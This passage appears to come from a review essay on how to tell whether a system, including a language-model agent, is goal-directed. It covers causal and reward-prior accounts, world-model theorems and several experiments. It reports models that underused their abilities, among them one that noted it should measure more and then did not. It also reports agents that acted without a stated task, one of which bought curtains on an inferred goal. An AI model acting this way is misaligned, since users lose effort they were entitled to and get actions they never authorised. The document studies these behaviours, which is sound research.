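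Their first example is the actor-critic system, which Kenton and colleagues had modelled as either two agents or one without showing why the second model was legitimate. The actor chooses action 0 or 1, and action $a$ leads to state 1 with probability $s_a$ and to state 0 otherwise. The two states give a reward of 1 with probabilities $r_0$ and $r_1$. The actor wants a high estimate and the critic wants one with a low squared error, so neither is trying to maximise the reward itself. The critic's best estimate for action $a$ is

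$$Q(a) = (1-s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1.$$

This is exactly the expected reward, so the actor chooses the action with the highest expected reward. For example, if $s_0 = 0.2$, $s_1 = 0.8$, $r_0 = 0.1$ and $r_1 = 0.9$, the estimates are 0.26 and 0.74, and the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the estimates also swap and the actor switches to action 0.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that one can leave the critic out and still predict the action for every setting of these probabilities. The remaining decision-maker is a rational agent whose utility is the reward. This explains why the system as a whole has an incentive to influence the state, although neither the actor nor the critic has one according to a standard graphical test.

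The proof relies on the critic being accurate about both actions. The critic's goal doesn't guarantee this, because its error is measured only on the action the actor takes. Suppose the critic correctly estimates 0.26 for action 0 but wrongly estimates 0 for action 1. The actor then always chooses action 0, so the critic's mistake is never corrected, and both are responding optimally to each other. The pair get 0.26 when they could get 0.74. Treating a real actor-critic system as a reward maximiser therefore requires evidence that it explores enough to correct such errors.

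Two agents with the same goal may also fail to act as a single agent. In another example from the paper, both agents get a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If each expects the other to choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can end up with the lower payoff. A single agent controlling both choices would always set both to 1 and get 2. If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the group behaves like a single agent.

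A further result gives conditions under which a group cannot be a non-trivial agent. If the mechanisms that make up the group's decision never respond to any other mechanism, and the simpler model keeps all the information the group acts on, then the group's policy in that model won't adapt either. The proof also requires every change in the simpler model to correspond to some change in the detailed one. The information condition matters because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on below 10°C, but the simpler model records every temperature below 15°C as "cold". If the weather gets colder, the heater will be on for more of the time recorded as "cold", although the thermostat's rule hasn't changed.

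### Scoring countries by how they respond

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well a single-agent model predicts a group's responses. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point, and lose from the world total. The researchers changed how much pollution the citizens wanted, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new outcome of the votes. They then treated each country as one agent with a utility of the same form as a citizen's, and trained a neural network to predict how each change affected the countries' utilities. They used 1,000 sets of changes for training and another 500 for testing.

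The baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any change. The table gives the average absolute error, summed over the five countries.

| How each country decides | Single-agent model | Baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the citizens' total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Take the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Let a random citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

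The first method, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, uses payments to give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly. The model's good result there is expected, because the citizens' utilities add up to a utility of exactly the form the model assumes. The median vote is a better test because it is not guaranteed to maximise any such utility, and the model still removes most of the error.

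In the third result, each country follows the wishes of a single rational citizen in any one vote, so it behaves like an agent. But the citizen changes randomly between votes, and a model with one fixed set of preferences per country can't predict who it will be. The large baseline error suggests that this randomness causes most of the difficulty. The model's failure to find a stable goal for a country therefore doesn't show that the country's choices serve no goal.

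The experiment combines elements of both accounts. Its evidence is responses to changed mechanisms, and its score measures how much better a goal predicts those responses than a rule that never adapts does. But the experiment tests only one form of utility, so a poor score could also mean that the group pursues a goal of another form.

### What adaptation reveals about a system's knowledge

A system can adapt by trial and error without a model of the world. But several theorems show that it needs knowledge of how the world works to adapt sufficiently well to enough changes without trial and error.

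The first, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, shows that the policies an optimal agent adopts after different changes to its environment determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility. The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another.

A numerical example from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* shows how this works. Suppose a farmer puts cheese on the left 70% of the time when a lamp is off and 10% of the time when it is on. A mouse must pick a side without seeing the lamp or the cheese. An experimenter who doesn't know the farmer's habits arranges for the lamp to be off with probability $q$, and otherwise puts the cheese on the right. The mouse knows this arrangement. Going left succeeds with probability $0.7q$, and going right succeeds with probability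 $0.3q + (1-q)$. These are equal when $q = 5/7$.

The mouse switches sides at $q = 5/7$, so the experimenter can calculate that the cheese is on the left with probability $1/(2q) = 0.7$ when the lamp is off. In a similar test with the lamp on, in which the experimenter otherwise puts the cheese on the left, the mouse switches at 5/9, so the cheese is on the right 90% of the time when the lamp is on. The lamp therefore affects where the farmer puts the cheese, and the experimenter has learned this from the mouse's choices, although the mouse never saw the lamp.

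The original theorem has demanding conditions:

- The system makes one decision, which affects its utility directly but doesn't change the environment.
- The best policy depends on the environment, so no single policy is always optimal.
- The system responds optimally to every local change in every environmental variable, and to every random mixture of such changes. A local change maps a variable's values to new ones without regard to any other variable, for example by swapping left and right.
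- The system knows which change has taken place.
- The experimenter knows the system's utility function.

Even then, the theorem excludes some finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable affects only how much the utility varies and not its average. For slightly suboptimal systems, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to their regret, and weak causal links may go undetected. The paper also proves the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies after such changes.

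The first condition rules out most of the agents discussed so far, including the mouse on the ice, whose choice affects where it ends up. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the result can also hold when actions change the environment. An earlier workshop version of the paper still assumes that the experimenter knows the decision's direct effects. In its example of an AI system that controls a sprinkler, the experimenter must already know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, but can recover how likely rain is in each month.

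### New goals and imperfect agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, change the goals the system has to pursue and leave the environment alone. They assume that the system can observe the whole state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. It also has to be competent at sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, meaning that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If an action leads to a particular next state with probability $P$, an experimenter can recover $P$ from the system's choices with an error of at most

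$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.11 for sequences of 51 subgoals and 0.05 for 201. To find $P$, the experimenter gives the system a choice between two incompatible goals, such as "at most 20 successes in 50 attempts" and "more than 20 successes in 50 attempts". Its choice shows which goal is more achievable, and varying the threshold narrows down $P$.

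This result depends on the system looking more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if the system pursues only goals it must achieve on the very next step, even an optimal policy reveals nothing about these probabilities. They also show that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, a system that knows how likely wet ground and a full pond are to occur together after each action can plan for any goal without knowing whether either one causes the other. It needs that causal knowledge if somebody drains the pond.

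The guarantee covers the worst case, so it no longer holds if the system always fails at even one goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent had at least one goal at which it always failed. Their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

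In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version that requires only good average performance and allows the system to act randomly. The argument treats each choice as a bet. If one bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, a system that falls 5% short of the best possible success rate can pick the worse bet at most 6.7% of the time, so it must usually be able to tell them apart. If the chances are 51% and 49%, even a system that always picks the worse bet falls less than 5% short. A system that performs well must therefore track the differences that matter for its tasks, but not necessarily any others.

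The result also covers systems that can't see the whole state of the world. Suppose a light shows a mouse where the cheese will be, and the mouse then walks down a dark corridor before choosing a side. If it reliably chooses correctly, it must have stored that information internally. But according to Nayebi, although good performance in this setting requires such a memory, it no longer guarantees that a full model of the environment can be recovered. Even knowing every effect of every action wouldn't settle what would have happened on a particular occasion if the system had acted differently.

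### From adaptive behaviour to inner structure

These theorems support a weaker conclusion about a system's inner workings than their titles might suggest. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses it to plan. A large enough table listing what to do for each goal would encode the same information as a planner that produced the same choices. One would have to look inside a system to find out whether it contains such a table or a planner.

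It also matters how the system adapts. A mouse that needs a hundred trials after every change may eventually find the best policy each time, and its complete response map would then reveal as much about the environment as that of a mouse that adapts at once. But the slow mouse learns much of this from the new trials, so we can't conclude that it knew how the environment worked beforehand. *Robust agents learn causal world models* therefore limits its conclusion about agents to systems that adapt without retraining. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a system that needs retraining can still count as an agent.

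The theorems also cannot establish that a system has a goal, because they take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning, each of which finds one of the environment, the goal and the policy from the other two. Planning finds the policy, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal, and their method finds the environment. They add that if one instead assumed that the system acts competently by its own model of the world, the method would recover that model, whether or not it is accurate.

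An observer who knows neither the system's goal nor its beliefs has a harder problem, which also affects the score for response maps. The fixed rule "right, then C" scored 0 in the fork because it led to C in one environment and A in the other. But a system that wanted C and didn't know that left and right had been swapped would do the same. The observer has to establish that the system could have found out about the swap before treating the 0 as evidence against a goal.

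## What do the two accounts say about language models?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Developers usually stop adjusting its weights before they release it, so a conversation doesn't change them. By the reasoning that applied to AlphaGo's policy network, the causal account would then count the released model as an agent only together with its training process. But unlike the Go network, a released language model can change its plan straight away if someone tells it halfway through a task that its actions now have different effects.

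### Is a notice a change of mechanism?

Suppose a language model has two tools, and the user always wants a file copied. Normally, tool 1 copies the file and tool 2 deletes it. A notice at the start of each conversation shows whether the tools work normally or have swapped functions. The model calls tool 1 in 95% of conversations with the normal notice and in 5% of those with the swap notice.

Jørgensen and colleagues require the policy of a non-trivial agent to differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. If the notice is an input to the decision, the model has a single policy that covers both notices, so it fails this condition. If the notice is part of the setting, the model meets the condition, because its probability of calling tool 1 falls from 0.95 to 0.05 when the notice changes. The verdict on the mouse that can see the cheese depended on the same modelling choice.

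It helps to separate the notice from the tools. The table shows the model's most likely first call in four cases.

| Tools | Notice | First call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Tool 1 | Copy |
| Swapped | Swapped | Tool 2 | Copy |
| Swapped | Normal | Tool 1 | Deletion |
| Normal | Swapped | Tool 2 | Deletion |

The model's first tool call depends on the notice and not on the tools, so the notice alone seems to be just another input. The mechanism intervention is the lasting change to the tools. The causal account also requires that the model have a chance to adapt to that change, and an accurate notice gives it one. Kenton and colleagues already accept this for people. Without a notice, the model can still learn of the change by calling a tool and reading the result.

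However, a person who hears that the trains have stopped will still take the bus tomorrow, while the language model loses the notice when the conversation ends, unless something stores it. The verdict therefore depends on which system one considers and what counts as an episode.

| System | One episode | After the tools swap | Causal verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model with fixed weights | A conversation | It follows the same rule from text to actions | Not an agent |
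| The model with the conversation so far | A tool call | Later calls change once the text reveals the swap | Can be an agent until the conversation ends |
| The model with tools and saved notes | A conversation | The notes change what it does in later conversations | Can be an agent while the notes last |
| The model with its training process | A training run | Retraining produces a different rule | Can be an agent |

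The last three systems must also pass the test for a terminal arrow. Suppose both tools copy files, so the choice between them makes no difference. A model that still switches tools whenever it reads about a swap is reacting to the wording rather than the consequences.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth*, a 2026 proposal for evaluating language-model agents, sets its threshold at the second row. It reserves the term "adaptive interaction" for a change of strategy in response to feedback within a session. This excludes a fixed policy that repeats itself whatever happens, and learning that happens only between sessions. If someone swaps the tools without notice and the model sees a file disappear, it passes this test by working out what happened and switching to tool 2, and fails if it calls tool 1 on the next file. This definition is sensible for predicting what a deployed system will do today, but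 it would exclude a system that learns only from its saved notes.

On the reward-prior account, it doesn't matter whether the weights are fixed. It is harder to decide which goal to test. "Copy the file" explains the model's behaviour only when the user wants a copy, and another user may want a poem. "Do what the prompt asks" is a better candidate across all conversations. Everitt and colleagues similarly treat the task as part of the policy's input and score the model against that task.

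### Looking for traces of a goal inside the network

In 2024, Xu and Rivera tried to extend their ratio of sampling methods to language models. Nobody can sample reward functions for a language model and compute the optimal policies, so they fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, using two kinds of training signal as substitutes for dense and sparse rewards. The dense signal penalised errors on every token (a word or piece of a word) of the text, while the sparse signal penalised errors on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens.

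Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart by their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The classifier learned from models trained on one dataset, GSM8K, and was tested on models trained on another, Orca Math. It correctly ranked one-token models as the most sparse, followed by ten-token models and then dense ones. They report an accuracy above 70% for the dense signal. The one-token classifier also labelled a model trained on human preferences between answers as sparse, with an accuracy of about 66%. They had hoped for this result because that training method gives one signal per text, but they call it tentative.

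A sparse training signal is only a rough proxy for a sparse reward. A sparse reward is permanently zero in most states, which changes the best policy and may require planning to reach the few states that matter. Penalising one random token changes much less. Suppose the penalties on the four tokens of an answer are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The dense signal is their average, 0.5. The sparse signal is one of the four, chosen at random, so it also averages 0.5 over many draws. Both signals push the model towards the same text, but the sparse one is noisier. The training signal also identifies the correct token, whereas a model trained on a reward has to find out which actions work.

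So the classifier may have detected noisy training rather than the pursuit of a simple goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge the related risk that it picked up side effects of their fine-tuning. They tested only one type of model.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this kind of search can work. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and tested whether a second classifier could identify each network's task from its raw weights. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that the goal can't be recognised from the weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 does the same thing as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 6.

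This is a fair warning about raw weights, but not a direct test of Xu and Rivera's method. Their classifier used activations as input, and all their models started as copies of the same network, so similar activation values were more likely to mean similar things across models.

Rajcic and Søgaard have another argument that doesn't depend on the experiment. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing the cheese as cheese. What the mouse is after then depends partly on which things around it are yellow, and inspecting its brain alone won't reveal that. The argument seems right, and it is a reason to experiment on the environment, for example by putting a yellow sponge in the maze and seeing where the mouse goes.

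### Separating effort from ability

A language model that does a task badly may be unable to do better, or it may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is meant to distinguish the two by comparing a system's actual performance with the best its abilities allow. In 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now long out of date, on tasks with three, four or five toy blocks.

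In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 10 cm and 9.5 cm high, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Averaging 16 readings of each reduces this to about 7%, so doing well depends more on measuring patiently than on skill.

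To measure a model's ability, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true block heights and built a tower from the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers shows how well the model would do if it measured as carefully in the full task as it did when estimating a single block.

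Suppose the blocks are 10, 9 and 8 cm high. A random pair has an average height of 18 cm. If the simulated towers average 18.8 cm and the model's real towers average 18.4 cm, its score is

$$\frac{18.4-18}{18.8-18} = 0.5.$$

The other tasks were harder. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that the environment would replace its action with a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these with measuring. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

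Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built poor towers without taking any. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers but did no better than the others at the larger task that included this step.

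Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell far short of what its abilities allowed. The length of the combined task doesn't fully explain this gap, because Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation.

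Everitt and colleagues point out that the scores measure effort towards the goal in the prompt. A model may also have learned in training to finish quickly and keep its answers short. If so, stopping after one measurement could be a good way to pursue both goals. An observer using the reward-prior account could check this by comparing how well "build a tall tower" and "build a tall tower in few steps" predict the number of measurements. An observer using the causal account could instead change the payoff, for example by making the penalty for a poor tower much larger, and see whether the model measures more.

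Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this method could answer some of their objections, because it takes a system's limits into account. Their general objection still applies, since the score depends on how the researcher divides the task. Everitt and colleagues themselves note that a model with a full score on one breakdown of a task might score lower on another. This is a good reason not to treat the score as a fixed property of the model. However, the models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which gives some support for a more stable trait.

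### Replacing the goal

Psychologists have a standard test for telling goal-directed actions from habits. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes this test as a possible experiment for language-model agents. An experimenter trains a subject to perform an action that earns some outcome, then makes the outcome worthless. The subject stops if the action was goal-directed and continues if it was a habit.

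Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They took situations from the middle of tasks in three simulated environments (household chores, science experiments and online shopping) and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models were still given a record of what they had done so far, and the instructions allowed them to ask what the task was.

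The models often carried on acting instead of asking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 81.3% of its responses in the household environment, 36.7% in the science environment and 94.6% in the shopping environment. Its behavior depended strongly on whether there was an apparent next step. In the household environment, it acted in 99.7% of responses when there was one, such as after picking up an object and arriving at a shelf, and in 28.9% when there was an open choice to make.

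Acting without a task isn't always a sign of habit, because some actions are useful for many goals and the history may reveal the goal. These explanations fit the shopping results less well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took an action in 960 shopping responses, and in 920 of them it wrote that it didn't know the requirements. Another language model, used as a judge, classified all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that no goal had been stated, inferred from its own earlier click that the user wanted grey curtains, and bought them.

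For the reward-prior account, the test compares the explanation that the model pursues the stated task with the explanation that it continues the usual sequence. The two usually predict the same actions. When the task is removed, only the second still predicts a particular next step, and it did surprisingly well.

The other experiment by Liu and colleagues is more useful to the causal account. They kept the situation the same but gave the model a new task that made the originally recorded action wrong. For example, if the page lists a product in blue and red, the recorded action might be to choose blue while the new task is to choose red. This changes which outcome counts as success, much as moving the cheese did for the mouse. The new task reaches the model through the prompt, so the test applies to the model together with its conversation.

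They did this with seven smaller models at several points during fine-tuning on recorded demonstrations. In most settings, the models repeated the wrong action more often as training went on. One model, which had learned to restate the task before acting, correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, but then put the one it was holding in a drawer. The models had apparently learned from the demonstrations to rely on the situation and neglect the task, since either one is enough to predict a recorded action.

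A model that stops repeating the old action has not necessarily found the right one. Like the erratic mouse, it may have switched to an action that serves no goal. Liu and colleagues also measured success over whole tasks, which helps address this problem. During training, they penalized models when a recorded response became too easy to predict from a similar but wrong task. This made one model, Qwen3-8B, repeat the wrong action less often and raised its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%.

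### Changing the map and the key

Arghal and colleagues kept the goal the same and changed the environment. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. Then they reflected, rotated or transposed the map, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. This rules out a fixed sequence of moves, which would fail on a reflected map. Together, the results form a small response map, so both accounts can use them.

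They also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model got the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves, and 75% of those were towards the key.

Removing the door breaks the link between the key and the goal, as the test for terminal arrows requires. A system directed only at reaching the goal would then stop pursuing the key, and this one mostly did. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the remaining pursuit comes from training text in which keys mean progress in a game. It could be a habit or a weak preference for keys. To find out, one could penalize picking up the key and see whether the model learns to avoid it.

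A bad move can also come from a wrong belief about the map. Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, then checked the model's moves against the reconstruction. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the reconstructed one. This is a promising way to separate goals from beliefs, but across grid sizes the reconstructed map explained fewer of the model's moves overall (82.5%) than the true map did (about 87%). Errors in the reconstruction may therefore account for some of the apparent agreement.

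Several of the same researchers later inferred the model's values too. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used inverse reinforcement learning on 3,194 of the model's decisions in a grid with a key and a door. They assumed that the model was more likely to move to a square with a higher value, and fitted the values to its choices. In situations not used in the fitting, values based on activations from before the model reasoned about its move predicted 29.2% of its actions, and values based on activations from after the reasoning predicted 45.2%. Guessing among the four possible moves would get 25% right.

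This method is close to the reward-prior account's, but it fits one set of values and doesn't compare them with a device. The low accuracy doesn't show that the model had no goal. The fitted values cover only one move ahead, and a simple description such as "get the key, then go through the door" might predict the model's moves better.

Okcu and colleagues also changed the model's reasoning by giving it part of the reasoning from a different decision and forcing it to choose a move. Its choice tended to follow the borrowed reasoning. The text that a model has written so far is therefore one of the causes of what it does next. This supports judging the model together with its conversation, because judging the weights alone leaves out a cause that an experimenter can change.
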